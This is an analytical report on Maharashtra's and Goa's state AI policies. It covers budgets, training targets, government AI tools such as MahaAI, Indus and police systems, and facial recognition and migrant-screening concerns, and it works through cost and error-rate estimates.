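| Centres | Total, Rs crore | Average per centre, Rs crore |
|---|---|---|
| Maharashtra: Navi Mumbai, Pune and Nagpur | 24 | 8 |
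| Kerala: Kochi and Thiruvananthapuram | 40 | 20 |
| National: healthcare, agriculture and sustainable cities | 990 | 330 |

The sums may cover different periods, and Maharashtra may add more later. Rs 8 crore could pay 20 engineers Rs 10 lakh a year each for four years, leaving nothing for equipment, although the centre could use the state's GPUs once they are available. A team of that size can adapt existing models to a few well-chosen problems but cannot run a broad research programme.

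### Training 200,000 people

According to Deccan Chronicle, Fadnavis said the state would teach AI skills to 200,000 young people and professionals through the Maharashtra AI Mission. The cabinet's statement, as reported, does not specify how long the courses will last, what people must be able to do by the end or who will certify them.

Without those details, the target could cover anything from a two-hour online video about chatbots to a year-long course in machine learning. Training 200,000 people would cost the state Rs 10 crore with short online courses at an assumed Rs 500 per person, or Rs 200 crore with longer, teacher-led courses at an assumed Rs 10,000 per person.

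One training centre cannot teach this many people in person. If courses begin in early 2027 and continue for four years, the state would have to train 50,000 people a year. A classroom that takes 40 students for a three-month course can train 160 people a year, so MCAT would need more than 300 classrooms. It will have to teach mostly online or set the courses and exams for colleges across the state.

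Some colleges may soon have suitable rooms. The national mission has approved 543 data and AI labs for smaller cities, according to ANI. Gujarat will put its 37 in industrial training institutes and polytechnics. Bose (2025) reports in *IndiaAI approves 27 data labs in tier 2 and 3 cities* that each lab in an earlier group could receive Rs 68.98 lakh over three years. At that rate, 100 labs would cost about Rs 69 crore over three years. If each lab trained 500 people a year, together they would train 200,000 in four years.

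India's existing National Skills Qualifications Framework places qualifications at levels from basic to advanced and specifies what a person at each level should know and be able to do. Maharashtra could require its courses to fit the framework and have an independent body run the exams, since a college that certifies its own students has an incentive to pass everyone.

Young people and professionals will need different courses. An accountant with 15 years' experience may need a week on how to check an AI system's work, while a graduate who wants to be a machine-learning engineer needs months of mathematics and programming. Employers would learn very little from a single certificate covering both.

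Attendance figures also overstate how many people learn something. Bose reports that Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana, the national short-course scheme, had trained 25.77 lakh people by July 2025 in subjects that included AI and cybersecurity, but had certified only 15.39 lakh, about 60 per cent. At the same rate, Maharashtra would certify about 119,000 of 200,000 trainees.

Even a certificate does not show that the training led to work. Many trainees would have found a job anyway, especially since people who sign up for an AI course tend to be more ambitious. Suppose 200,000 people are trained and 60 per cent of them have a job a year later, compared with 50 per cent of similar people who did not take the course. The state could truthfully report that 120,000 trainees were in work, but only 20,000 of them would not otherwise have had a job.

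The real effect may be even smaller. *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017), a review of randomised trials by the World Bank economist David McKenzie, found that vocational training raised employment by about 2 percentage points on average. At that rate, around 4,000 more people would be in work. The courses in those trials were not about AI, and a good course in a skill that employers badly want could do better, but the state would need evidence before claiming that it had.

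If applicants outnumber places, Maharashtra could get that evidence cheaply by choosing among qualified applicants by lottery. With applicants' permission, researchers could then use provident fund records to compare the employment and pay of winners and losers after six and twelve months. For professionals who already have jobs, pay would be the better measure.

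## AI in Maharashtra's own departments and the rules for its use

Maharashtra's departments were using AI before the cabinet approved the policy in April 2026, and they have since bought or built more. At Mumbai Tech Week in May, Fadnavis listed farming, policing, healthcare, city administration and disaster management as areas where the state already uses it. News On AIR reported that one example is MahaVISTAAR-AI, which gives farmers crop advice. In the policy's seventh pillar, the state promises a permanent ethical framework for such systems and a yearly audit of every department.

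### MahaAI and Indus

On 24 June Fadnavis launched MahaAI, a platform that helps officials draft, translate and summarise documents, search for information and write reports. The National Informatics Centre (NIC), the national government's IT agency, developed it. The platform runs in the State Data Centre, according to NIC Maharashtra's *Hon’ble Chief Minister of Maharashtra, launches MAHA-AI* (2026). This location is the main safeguard, because officials with MahaAI have less reason to paste confidential files into a foreign chatbot. NIC also mentions "advanced security features" without describing them, and gives no figures for accuracy or time saved.

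ThePrint's *Fadnavis launches indigenous ‘Maha AI’ model, rolls out digital governance reforms* (2026) reports that Fadnavis said the AI was trained on the government's own data. More likely, MahaAI uses an existing model that looks things up in government documents. Digital Watch's *MahaAI Building Safe Secure & Smart Governance* (2026) reports that Praveen Pardeshi of MITRA, the state's policy think tank, described a similar system called MahaGPT at an AI summit in February. MahaGPT answers questions about more than 150,000 Government Resolutions. If the average resolution is 2,000 tokens long, they contain 300 million tokens in total, about 0.2 per cent of the minimum for training even a small 8-billion-parameter model from scratch.

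Looking up old orders has a risk of its own, because an assistant could accurately quote a rule that the government dropped years ago.

Indus, the Sarvam AI assistant that the state approved in August, does much the same work as MahaAI. According to Outlook Business, it will also connect to officials' email and electronic files where possible, and draft replies under the Right to Information Act, the national law that lets citizens request government records. It could therefore handle almost anything a citizen has written to the government.

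The company promises to keep all government data in India on audited systems, and Sarvam AI's *Sarvam partners with the Government of Maharashtra to deploy Indus* adds that the state can inspect them. These promises protect the data but don't make the drafts correct. If Indus misses a document and an official signs a reply saying no such record exists, the applicant can appeal but may have no reason to suspect a mistake. Two Indian company-law tribunals have already made a similar error. The Supreme Court set aside their orders on 2 July because the orders relied on precedents that AI had invented, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

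The approved first-year cost of Rs 5.63 crore matches the fees that Outlook Business lists. Licences for 2,500 users at Rs 1,200 each per month come to Rs 3.6 crore, set-up and maintenance add Rs 1.17 crore, and 18 per cent GST makes up the rest. The two-year figure of Rs 11.26 crore is exactly double, even though the discounted licence price lasts only 12 months. At the standard price of Rs 2,500, the second year would cost about Rs 9.1 crore, so the two years could cost nearly Rs 15 crore unless Sarvam extends the discount.

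The same resolution approved a one-month trial of Samvaad, a Sarvam voice agent that will phone tuberculosis patients in local languages. Even a list of these patients' phone numbers is sensitive, because it identifies people with a disease that still carries a stigma. The agent could also disclose the diagnosis to a relative or employer who answers the phone, and keeping the data in India would not prevent that.

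MahaAI will also use two of Sarvam's speech models for four months, and the state will pay by the minute or by the character. Recordings will presumably go to Sarvam's servers for processing, in which case not all of MahaAI's data will stay on the government's own machines.

### AI in criminal investigations

The state-owned company MARVEL, which Maharashtra set up in March 2024, develops AI tools for the police and other departments. Its best-known system is MahaCrimeOS AI, which it built with Microsoft and the Indian company CyberEye to investigate cybercrime. An officer uploads a complaint with bank statements, screenshots or handwritten notes. The system extracts the details, opens a case file, suggests next steps and drafts letters asking banks to freeze accounts or phone companies to supply call records.

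Police in Nagpur district have used it since April 2025. One officer there said he could now handle seven or eight cases a month instead of one, according to *A race against time* (Lim, 2025), an article published by Microsoft. In a fraud case involving 40 to 50 banks, he gathered the information in about a week, a job he said would once have taken two to three months.

The improvement is plausible, since much of the work had been writing letters. But it is one officer's estimate, published in a supplier's own publicity, with no comparison to stations that lacked the software. MARVEL's chief executive, Harssh Poddar, was also the police superintendent of Nagpur Rural, so he led both the developer and the force that tried its product. Even with the faster paperwork, police had recovered only about Rs 8 lakh of the more than Rs 30 lakh that the victim in that case had lost.

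Lim reports that the state would extend MahaCrimeOS from 23 stations to all 1,100. *Maharashtra leads India's AI-powered cybercrime fight* (2025), a Microsoft press release from the same day, says only that Fadnavis "proposed" the expansion. It is not clear how many stations had the system a year later.

DeepEye AI, a system that police in Beed district developed themselves, had the closest thing to an outside test. It can draft a first information report (FIR), the document that opens a criminal case, in three to four minutes instead of three to four hours. It also suggests which laws apply, looks for contradictions in witness statements and searches CCTV footage. In July 2026, a company executive, a manager from a national computing research centre and a university professor spent a day reviewing 65 test cases. *DeepEye AI* (Gajbhiye, 2026) reports that they were satisfied with the system's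 technical abilities, but relies on a police press release and gives no error rate.

Sixty-five cases are too few to rule out serious mistakes. If the system got one draft in 50 badly wrong, a sample of 65 would still have about a one in four chance of containing no such draft.

Another concern is that Beed police trained DeepEye on records of accusations rather than court findings. They used every FIR registered in the district since 2017 and more than 800 charge sheets. If officers charged people from one community more readily in the past, the system may learn to suggest the same charges.

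Results from MARVEL's other work are also hard to judge. The company's tools helped identify 5,600 cases of malnutrition in Sindhudurg district, according to NITI Aayog's *‘MARVEL’ Brings AI-Powered Crime Prediction to Maharashtra’s Law Enforcement* (2025). The article carries a disclaimer that the think tank does not validate such submissions. The number of cases the tools missed or flagged by mistake would be a better measure of how well they work. According to Digital Watch, the state's cyber police reported freezing more than Rs 1,000 crore of stolen money in six months with the help of AI, but they also had a 24-hour helpline and over 150 consultants.

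In November Fadnavis announced another system, Tapas Sarathi, which will cover an investigation from the FIR to the charge sheet, according to Prokerala's *Maha CM Fadnavis inaugurates high-tech facilities for Brihanmumbai Police Commissionerate* (2026). DeepEye already covers the same steps, and MahaCrimeOS covers some of them. Before paying for a third system, the state could test all three on the same few hundred closed cases and compare their mistakes.

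### Facial recognition

An upgrade of Mumbai's CCTV network will add large-scale facial recognition by February 2027, along with number plate recognition and detection of traffic offences, according to Hindustan Times' *Mumbai CCTV network to get AI upgrade with facial recognition* (2026). Mistaking a passer-by for a wanted criminal can be much more serious than an error in a letter to a bank, which is usually easy to correct. The upgrade costs Rs 2,098.92 crore (about $226 million), more than seven times the Rs 285 crore of state money announced so far for the AI policy and Indus.

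Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes when it scans a whole city. Suppose the cameras compare a million faces a day with a list of wanted people and wrongly match one face in 1,000. Police would get about 1,000 false alerts a day. If the system also recognised 90 of 100 wanted people who passed the cameras, about 92 per cent of alerts would still be false.

Maharashtra's legislators have objected to a facial recognition system in the legislature building. On 30 June Aditya Thackeray, an opposition member, asked how the system had come to include members' faces without their consent, and which company held the data. Aslam Shaikh of the Congress party added that if photographs were enough to create such a database, ordinary citizens' privacy was at risk too.

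Yogesh Kadam, the junior home minister, replied that the legislature's secretariat answers to the Speaker, not the government, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Govt To Set Up Expert Panel Within 30 Days* (2026). He said that, to his knowledge, the system used photographs the legislature already had. This second point strengthens Shaikh's argument, because the state also has a photograph of everyone with a driving licence.

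Kadam promised that a committee of specialists would be set up within 30 days to write procedures for using AI. On 20 August, three weeks after that deadline, the Home Department created a committee with a single member, the head of the state's cyber police. It will write procedures for smart glasses and other wearable devices, according to *Maharashtra Forms Panel To Frame SOP For Use Of AI-Powered Smart Glasses* (Mhamunkar, 2026).

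This is probably the committee that Kadam promised, since the June debate began with a motion on smart glasses. If so, legislators asked about state surveillance and the response was a study of surveillance by people wearing smart glasses. The officer in charge also leads a unit that uses AI for monitoring. The report is due around 20 December.

### The speech tool for finding suspected migrants

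Civil-society groups and journalists have objected most strongly to a tool meant to identify suspected illegal immigrants from Bangladesh and Rohingya refugees by how they speak. The state is developing it with the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay for Rs 3 crore, and police would use it for initial screening. In January Fadnavis put its reliability at about 60 per cent (Gupta, 2026, *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay Plans AI-Based Language Tool To Flag Suspected Bangladeshi Nationals*).

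It is not clear what he meant by reliability. If 50 of every 1,000 people screened are in India illegally, and the tool is right 60 per cent of the time for both them and everyone else, it would correctly flag 30 of the 50 and wrongly flag 380 of the other 950. About 93 per cent of the people it flagged would be in India legally.

More data could reduce the errors, but Tech Policy Press' *India Is Using AI to Police Identity and Expel Minorities* reports that researchers doubt accent and dialect can identify nationality at all. The argument is strong for Bengali, which 97 million Indians gave as their mother tongue in the 2011 census, because people on both sides near the Bangladesh border speak similar dialects. The article also warns that software repeats its errors consistently, so it could keep flagging people who speak a particular dialect.

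The Quint connects the tool to the state's plans for a permanent detention centre for foreigners. It also notes that in June 2025 the government ordered checks of welfare recipients' documents to find alleged illegal immigrants. If officials used the tool for both purposes, a mistake could lead to someone being detained and losing their welfare benefits.

The government has replied that the tool will only assist officials and will not be final proof of nationality, according to The Tatva's *How Maharashtra plans to use AI to identify suspected illegal migrants*. Fadnavis also promised that it would be "foolproof" within six months, Tech Policy Press reports. Limiting the tool to assisting officials offers less protection than it seems to, because Indian law requires anyone the authorities suspect of being a foreigner to prove otherwise. A construction worker without a birth certificate may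 find that very difficult, even if the software's result is not final proof.

Responsibility for the tool is also unclear. Reports named the state's IT department as IIT Bombay's partner, but Shelar, the minister in charge of that department, told Scroll that the chief minister's office was handling the project.

### The 50 tools and the readiness audit

The Hitavada reports that the policy's 50 AI tools and use-cases are meant for industry and business. Shelar separately mentioned AI agents for dealings between citizens and the administration. The government has not announced what the 50 will be, who will build them or when they are due.

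The target is easy to meet because a "use-case" can be a description of a task, such as spotting cracks in machine parts, without any working software. Counting the tools that at least 100 firms still use after a year would be more informative.

For the government's own systems, the important promises are the ethical framework and the yearly "AI readiness audit". The state wants to become the "National Centre for Ethical and Inclusive AI Development", and Hindusthan Samachar reports that it hopes to be a model for the rest of the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet's statement, as reported, leaves out almost everything that would show whether the audit can achieve this:

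- who will carry out the audits
- what criteria they will use
- whether departments must publish the results
- what happens to a department that fails

The October committees don't fill these gaps, since none of the duties that Free Press Journal lists involves ethics or the audits.

The choice of auditor matters most. If each department assesses itself, nearly all will pass. Shelar's department has more expertise, but it also promotes AI and bought Indus, so it would be checking its own work. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits the national and state governments' accounts, would be more independent. That office has examined large IT systems, including the Aadhaar identity system, and its reports on a state go to the state's legislature.

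The higher education department has started to write its own rules. In September it set up a ten-member committee to draft guidelines on ethical AI, cybersecurity and data protection, according to *Maharashtra Forms AI Governance Committee To Transform Higher & Technical Education System* (Mhamunkar, 2026). The same committee will recommend AI projects. *Maha govt forms AI, data analytics governance committee for higher education* (Prokerala, 2026) lists officials and university administrators as members but no students, although the department wants to use predictive analytics and automated decision support in colleges.

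### How a department can pass the audit with a harmful system

"Readiness" usually refers to an organisation rather than a particular piece of software. The table compares a readiness audit with two other checks that governments use for AI.

| Check | Question | Evidence | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness audit | Can the department use AI? | Digital records, trained staff, computers, security | At regular intervals |
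| Impact assessment | What could this system do to people? | Who could suffer, how badly, and how they can appeal | Before use |
| Independent audit | Does the system behave as claimed? | Error rates that outsiders measure on real cases | Before use and regularly afterwards |

Goa's draft policy requires an impact assessment for high-risk systems. Maharashtra's policy, as reported, requires only the readiness audit.

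Along with MahaAI, Fadnavis launched MahaDBT 2.0, a new version of the state's portal for welfare payments. It cuts the application from 138 fields to 66 by filling in details the government already has. The state has also created a shared pool of data, MahaSarathi, which Fadnavis said would help remove duplicate recipients and detect misuse, ThePrint reported.

A department could use this data to build an AI tool that flags ineligible recipients and stops their payments. If the department had clean digital records, trained staff and secure servers, it would easily pass the readiness audit.

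An impact assessment would cover problems that the readiness audit does not. A widow whose payments are stopped might have no other income while she appeals. Two women with the same name in one village could look like one person claiming twice, and a name spelled differently in Marathi and English could look like a false identity. If the department stops payments before anyone checks the tool's flag, the tool should fail the assessment.

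An independent audit would measure how often such mistakes happen. Suppose the scheme has a million recipients, of whom 20,000 are ineligible, and the tool catches 90 per cent of the ineligible and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the eligible.

| | Eligible | Ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 29,400 | 18,000 | 47,400 |
| Not flagged | 950,600 | 2,000 | 952,600 |
| Total | 980,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

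The department could truthfully say that the tool is right about 97 per cent of recipients, even though 62 per cent of the people who lost their payments were entitled to them. If the benefit were Rs 1,500 a month, the tool would wrongly withhold about Rs 4.4 crore every month. An auditor should also check whether the errors fall mainly on one group, such as tribal families with incomplete records.

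Something like this has happened in neighbouring Telangana, where a system called Samagra Vedika links records from different departments. In 2024 Al Jazeera reported that the system had confused a poor rickshaw puller with a car owner with a similar name, and that the rickshaw puller's family had lost its subsidised food as a result.

A yearly check of departments' staff and computers does not meet the standards that two people described at the state's own session at the February summit. Suresh Sethi, who runs Protean eGov Technologies, a company that builds digital systems for governments, favours using AI to decide who is eligible for welfare. But he said such decisions must be explainable and open to audit, and that people must be able to appeal to a human. Shelar himself called for "auditable" AI in welfare and policing, and warned that without trustworthy governance AI could bring bias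 and secrecy.

### Whether Maharashtra is the first state with an ethical AI framework

The Hitavada reported that Shelar said Maharashtra would be the first Indian state to create a separate framework for ethical AI. Tamil Nadu had one almost six years earlier.

The Government of Tamil Nadu's *Tamil Nadu Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020* lists six subjects for evaluating an AI system: transparency and audit, accountability and legal issues, misuse protection, the digital divide and missing data, ethics, and fairness and equity. It also recommends the DEEP-MAX scorecard to guide the introduction of AI systems. According to Inc42's *Blockchain This Week*, the state was to use both to evaluate every system before releasing it to the public. IndiaAI (2020), the national government's AI website, called Tamil Nadu the first Indian state with its own AI policy.

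Rajasthan also launched an AI policy before Maharashtra, in January 2026. IMPRI's *Rajasthan AI/ML Policy 2026* lists an ethical and responsible AI framework among the policy's main parts.

Shelar's claim could be true only in a narrow sense, for example if "separate" means a permanent framework with compulsory yearly audits. Even then, "separate" better describes Tamil Nadu's 2020 policy, which was entirely about safe and ethical AI. Maharashtra's framework is one of seven pillars in a policy mostly about investment, computing and training.

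Tamil Nadu's checks are also better designed, because they apply to individual systems, but it is less clear how often departments have used them. An order from the Government of Tamil Nadu (2024) for a new AI mission again called for guidelines on bias, transparency, accountability and privacy, which suggests that the 2020 policy had not settled those questions. Maharashtra could still be the first state to publish a score for every AI system that its departments use.

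### Which risks the rules cover

The readiness audit could reduce some common risks, such as untrained staff, poor records and weak security. National law covers others, and some have no specific rule.

| Risk | Maharashtra's framework, as reported | National law |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained staff or insecure computers | Readiness audit | Security duties for personal data |
| False statement in a reply to a citizen | No specific rule | Appeals under the Right to Information Act |
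| Welfare software wrongly stops a payment | No specific rule | Court challenge, but no duty to test the software first |
| Cameras match the wrong person | No specific rule | Constitutional right to privacy, but no accuracy standard |
| Speech tool flags an Indian citizen | No specific rule | The person must prove citizenship |
| Someone secretly films people with smart glasses | Outside the AI policy; the Home Department is writing procedures | Existing privacy offences |

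The data protection Act does little to regulate police and welfare systems. It exempts the investigation and prevention of crime from most of its duties, and in many cases the state can use personal data to provide subsidies and benefits without asking for new consent. The Act also regulates the handling of data more than the quality of decisions, so a department can store a record lawfully and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

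India has no dedicated law on facial recognition, Kava and Karunakaran note in *Explained*, an account of a Delhi High Court case about police surveillance of a protest. The main protection comes from a 2017 Supreme Court judgment, *Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, which recognised privacy as a fundamental right. Under that judgment, the state needs a law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means before it intrudes on anyone's privacy. An AI policy is not a law, so Maharashtra's policy could not authorise Mumbai's cameras even if it mentioned them. The police would have to rely on their general powers, which long predate facial recognition.

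National AI guidance is unlikely to stop a risky state project. The national guidelines call for fairness and clear accountability but, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", according to the Press Information Bureau. A new national body is to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to another edition of IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, but the Data Protection Board is not a member. Software that guesses nationality from an accent would be an obvious candidate for "defer", but Maharashtra could probably go ahead with it anyway because policing is a state subject.

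## Goa's policy from draft to final version

Goa's draft has no investment target and leaves job numbers to a later action plan. The Government of Goa wants the state to become India's "Responsible AI and Applied Innovation Hub", which means using AI carefully in public services and local industries rather than competing to host the most computing power.

### Why a small state chose applied AI

In an annex to the draft, the government compares Goa with nine other states and concludes that Goa's strengths are its ability to act quickly, its culture and its natural environment, rather than size. That is a realistic position for a state that has nearly 350 IT companies and start-ups, according to NDTV's *Coastal Charm To Tech Ambition*, and could not outbid Maharashtra or Telangana for large data centres.

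Goa had over 10.8 million tourist arrivals in 2025, according to the draft, or more than seven for every resident. Tourism makes up about 16 per cent of the state's economy. A company with software that predicts crowds or spots dangerous currents could test it on Goa's beaches and sell it to other coastal states.

The draft focuses on seven sectors: fisheries, tourism, healthcare, education, farming, city administration, and mining and the environment. Its plans include fish price forecasts, satellite monitoring of mines and a Konkani-language app for farmers who grow cashew, paddy and coconut. Some of the research behind the draft looks hasty, since it puts the number of fishing households at about 300, while a 2010 national census of marine fishers counted more than 2,000 in Goa.

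Departments can also start such projects without the policy. In July, three months before the final version, the Tourism Department invited proposals for an AI tourism platform and two heritage cruise vessels, according to The Navhind Times' *Goa tourism to get AI boost* (2026). The winning bidder is to finance, build and operate the project, so it may cost the state little but will have to make money from tourists or businesses.

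### Schools and certificates

The draft makes AI a compulsory subject in Classes VI to XII, roughly ages 11 to 18, by the 2027-28 school year. The state would open AI laboratories in 50 government schools and train 500 teachers by 2027. It would also fund ten PhD fellowships a year.

Every AI lab, including those in schools, must produce a minimum number of projects that companies adopt each year, or the state may move its resources elsewhere. This condition is reasonable for a research centre but unsuitable for a school, where a class of 12-year-olds could lose its computers because no company adopted its projects.

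The largest target is 50,000 AI-certified professionals by 2030. That is about one in 30 of Goa's residents at the 2011 census and, relative to population, about 19 times as large as Maharashtra's plan to train 200,000. To reach it, Goa may have to count many people with short online certificates. The draft also requires every government officer to take a national online course called YUVA AI for All, and every technical graduate to have an AI certificate by 2028.

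A network of 100 "AI coaches" would help with the training. The draft describes them as industry experts but would draw them from the 500 newly trained schoolteachers, so it probably combines two different plans.

### Computing power and a Konkani model

Goa plans to get about 100 GPUs through partnerships with national computing programmes and cloud companies rather than buy them, because purchased machines would become obsolete and need maintenance. At the national rate of about Rs 140 an hour for an H100, running 100 GPUs continuously would cost about Rs 12 crore a year. That many GPUs could fine-tune about a dozen medium-sized models at once, which is probably enough for Goa's start-ups and universities.

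The draft schedules the GPUs for its last phase, from April 2028 to March 2029. This is hard to understand, since the main benefit of renting is that users can start immediately. Start-ups would need the computing power in the first year, when the state wants them to begin test projects.

The state's best-known project is a large language model for Konkani, Goa's official language. About 2.3 million Indians gave Konkani as their mother tongue in 2011. Goa would develop the model with Goa University, the Konkani research institute Thomas Stephens Konknni Kendr, and the national government's language translation programme, BHASHINI, and release it as open source.

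Konkani has far less text than Marathi, so the state will have to adapt an existing model. The draft mentions IndicTrans2, a translation model from IIT Madras that already covers Konkani. The state will also have to decide how to handle different scripts, because a model trained mostly on one would work poorly for readers of another. Official Konkani uses Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, but many Goan Catholics write it in the Roman alphabet.

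Voice services would avoid part of that problem, because people could ask about a pension, for example, without typing in any script. A July workshop in Panaji, Goa's capital, discussed "voice-first" public services in Konkani, according to Prokerala's *MeitY partners Goa to advance language-first digital public infrastructure* (2026).

A table in the draft's annex calls Goa the only state with a dedicated regional-language AI programme, but also lists a Telugu model in Telangana and a Tamil one in Tamil Nadu. The plans for Marathi, which many Goans speak, are less clear. In April Khaunte promised services in Konkani and Marathi, according to The Goan's *AI draft policy to be out on May 4* (2026), but the chatbot in the draft would use Konkani, Hindi and English.

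### Three centres and five global companies

Three Centres of Excellence would work on coasts and the environment, healthcare, and tourism and heritage. Each would get Rs 10 crore over five years, or Rs 2 crore (about $215,000) a year.

To keep its funding, a centre must have at least three AI systems in use by companies or the government every year. Maharashtra has announced no such condition for its own centres. The condition will probably discourage research that nobody uses, but it also favours easy projects, since three simple chatbots would satisfy it and a good model of coastal erosion that took three years to build would not.

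Goa also wants five global AI companies to open offices by 2028. Its main offer is to refund the state's share of GST for seven years to companies that set up research centres with at least 50 Goan employees. The refund is worth little to many companies, because a research centre that works for a foreign parent usually exports its services, and exports carry no GST.

### The two-stage scheme for small firms

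The draft's scheme to help small firms adopt AI is called Udyam AI in some places and AI Disha in others. It aims to help 200 MSMEs a year, in two stages:

1. The firm gets a free diagnosis and attends a workshop to find out which of its problems AI could solve. It cannot get any money without completing this stage.
2. The firm submits a plan for using AI, with specific results it expects. If officials approve the plan, the state pays 25 per cent of the capital cost, up to Rs 10 lakh (about $10,800).

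The firm must then report after six and twelve months whether it is using the system. If it is not, and has no good reason, the state can recover a proportionate part of the subsidy.

A seafood exporter that spent Rs 12 lakh on a demand-forecasting system would receive Rs 3 lakh. If it installed the system in only two of its four warehouses, the state might ask for half of that money back, although the draft does not define "proportionate". A firm would reach the limit by spending Rs 40 lakh, so one that spent Rs 80 lakh would get back only 12.5 per cent of its costs.

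If all 200 firms claimed the maximum, the subsidy would cost Rs 20 crore a year, or Rs 60 crore over three years. The actual cost would almost certainly be far lower. If half the firms went on to the second stage and spent Rs 10 lakh each, the state would pay Rs 2.5 crore a year.

The Government of Goa's *Overview on MSMEs in Goa* (2026) counts 91,034 registered MSMEs in May, of which 98.3 per cent were micro enterprises. Over three years, the scheme would reach about one in 150 registered MSMEs. If only the 1,528 small and medium-sized firms took part, it could reach about two in five of them, a much larger share than Maharashtra's plan to subsidise 5,000 firms would reach.

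The order of the stages is the scheme's best feature. Many small-business owners don't know what AI could do for them, and a subsidy without advice may only help a salesman sell them something they don't need. The draft doesn't specify who will carry out the diagnosis. A company that also sells AI software will tend to find problems that its own product solves. The draft's preference for Goa-based suppliers makes this conflict of interest more likely, because in a small state the same few companies may both diagnose problems and sell the software.

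The draft's measure of success is also weak. It counts "MSMEs supported", which could include a firm that attended the workshop and never used AI. The reports after six and twelve months would provide a better measure, the number of firms still using what the state helped them buy.

### What changed in the final version

Khaunte had invited people to the Goa AI Tech Conclave, a technology conference that the Marathi newspaper Tarun Bharat (2026) announced for 22 and 23 October. The government unveiled the final policy on the first day. The table compares the draft with Business Standard's 5 November description of the final policy, rather than with the policy's text.

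| | Draft | Final version, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "Responsible AI and Applied Innovation Hub" | India's AI capital |
| Outlay | No total | About Rs 250 crore over three years, with Rs 50 crore in the first |
| Small firms helped | 200 a year | Up to 600 |
| Help for small firms | Free diagnosis, then a 25 per cent capital subsidy up to Rs 10 lakh | Free readiness assessments, subsidised advice, mentoring and help with data protection rules |
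| AI in schools | From 2027-28 | From 2027-28 |
| School labs | 50 | Up to 50 |
| People certified by 2030 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Who they must include | At least 20 per cent "women and youth" | At least 25 per cent women, and 30 per cent people under 30 |

The final policy clearly improves the rule on who gets certified. Under the draft, the state could have met its 20 per cent minimum by certifying 10,000 young men and no women. It must now certify at least 12,500 women, though this proportion is still only half their share of the population.

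The draft set a target of helping 200 small firms a year. The final version changes this to "up to 600" over three years, which is the same total but is now a limit. The target for school labs also became a limit. The government could therefore open 20 labs and help 300 firms without breaking either promise.

Goa has probably dropped the capital subsidy from its final policy. Business Standard lists four kinds of help for small firms but not this subsidy, which would be the most valuable at up to Rs 10 lakh. However, the article is short and also omits the GPUs, the Konkani model and the Centres of Excellence, which the state is unlikely to have dropped. Until the government confirms the subsidy, firms that buy software can't count on getting a quarter of the price back.

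Dropping the subsidy would save a lot of money. Assuming an assessment costs Rs 50,000, 600 of them would cost Rs 3 crore, while the subsidy could cost up to Rs 60 crore. Advice may also suit a four-person guesthouse better than a discount on equipment. But a firm that has found a good use for AI and can't afford it would get less help than the draft promised.

### Whether Rs 250 crore is enough

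The draft left the budget to later Finance Department orders, so the outlay is the most important addition to the final version. It comes to about Rs 1,700 per resident, based on the 2011 census. Maharashtra has so far announced Rs 285 crore, or about Rs 25 per resident, although its subsidies to companies will add to that.

The table estimates the most that the draft's main programmes could cost. It includes the capital subsidy, in case it survived.

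| Programme | Assumption | Cost, Rs crore |
|---|---|---|
| Capital subsidy for small firms | 600 firms at the Rs 10 lakh limit | 60 |
| Certificates | 50,000 people at Rs 10,000 each | 50 |
| 100 GPUs | Three years at Rs 140 an hour | 37 |
| School labs | 50 labs at Rs 69 lakh, the national limit for a data lab | 34 |
| Centres of Excellence | Three at Rs 10 crore, over five years | 30 |
| Total | | 211 |

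Rs 250 crore would therefore cover these programmes and leave about Rs 39 crore for everything else, including the Konkani model, staff and office space for start-ups. Under the draft, departments must request money for AI projects from their own budgets, so the Rs 250 crore might not pay for a hospital's diagnostic software.

The government will have more trouble spending the first Rs 50 crore on time than finding it. The outlay starts in the financial year ending 31 March 2027, and the government unveiled the policy with just over five months of that year left. Goa is also due to elect a new legislature in early 2027. Once the Election Commission announces the dates, its code of conduct will stop the state from announcing new grants until the vote is over. Most of the money will probably have to wait for the next government, which could change the policy.

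### The consultation and the missed deadline

The government consulted industry before it consulted the public. On 5 March, officials, technology experts, industry bodies and academics met in Panaji, and technology firms joined online (The Goan, *Goa begins consultations to frame State AI policy*, 2026). A month later, the IT department discussed a revised draft with the Goa Technology Association (Goa Plus News, *Goa advances AI Mission under Rohan Khaunte as policy draft takes shape*, 2026). Other citizens could not read the text until almost four weeks after that.

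Khaunte told reporters that the public would have 15 days from 4 May to comment on the draft, a short time for a 43-page policy. The draft provides for 45 to 60 days of consultation on three later documents, including its ethics framework.

It is not clear who commented on the draft or whether the government changed anything because of the comments. The higher share of women among certified people could be a response to criticism, or officials may have noticed the problem themselves. A short list of the main suggestions, with the department's reasons for accepting or rejecting each, would have shown people whether commenting was worthwhile.

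The final policy was late. ThePrint's *Goa govt to roll out AI, deep-tech policy in 100 days* reports that on 13 March Khaunte promised to notify, or formally issue, a policy within 100 days, which made it due on 21 June. When he released the draft in April, the government said it had fulfilled the commitment in half the time, according to The Goan's *Draft AI policy released; public consultation from May 4* (2026). But Khaunte had promised to issue the policy itself, and the final version came 223 days after that promise. Even if the 100 days had restarted in April, the government would have missed the deadline by more than two months.

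The delay may have been useful if officials spent it working out the budget. Giving the public some of the extra months to comment on the draft would have been even more useful.

### Doubts about delivery

The Goan's *Goa’s draft AI policy* (2026), an editorial published the day after the draft went online, praised the attention to Konkani and to local industries such as tourism. It doubted that the state could carry out its plans, and called the target for global AI companies overambitious without better infrastructure and a better investment climate. The criticism seems fair, since the main tax refund would be worth little to many of those companies.

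The editorial also warned that AI services could become a barrier for people with poor internet access or few digital skills. The draft promises to keep offline channels open for farmers who want advice, but makes no such promise for users of other state services. Requiring every AI service to have a counter or telephone line would solve much of this problem.

Finally, it questioned whether the new AI Advisory Council would have enough authority, money and independence. On paper the council has authority, because it can approve budgets and must meet every quarter, but it has little independence. The chief minister or another minister leads it, the IT minister is vice-chair, and the IT department's secretary is its member secretary. Five of the other seats go to industry associations and start-ups, some of which may want contracts or subsidies from the programmes the council oversees.

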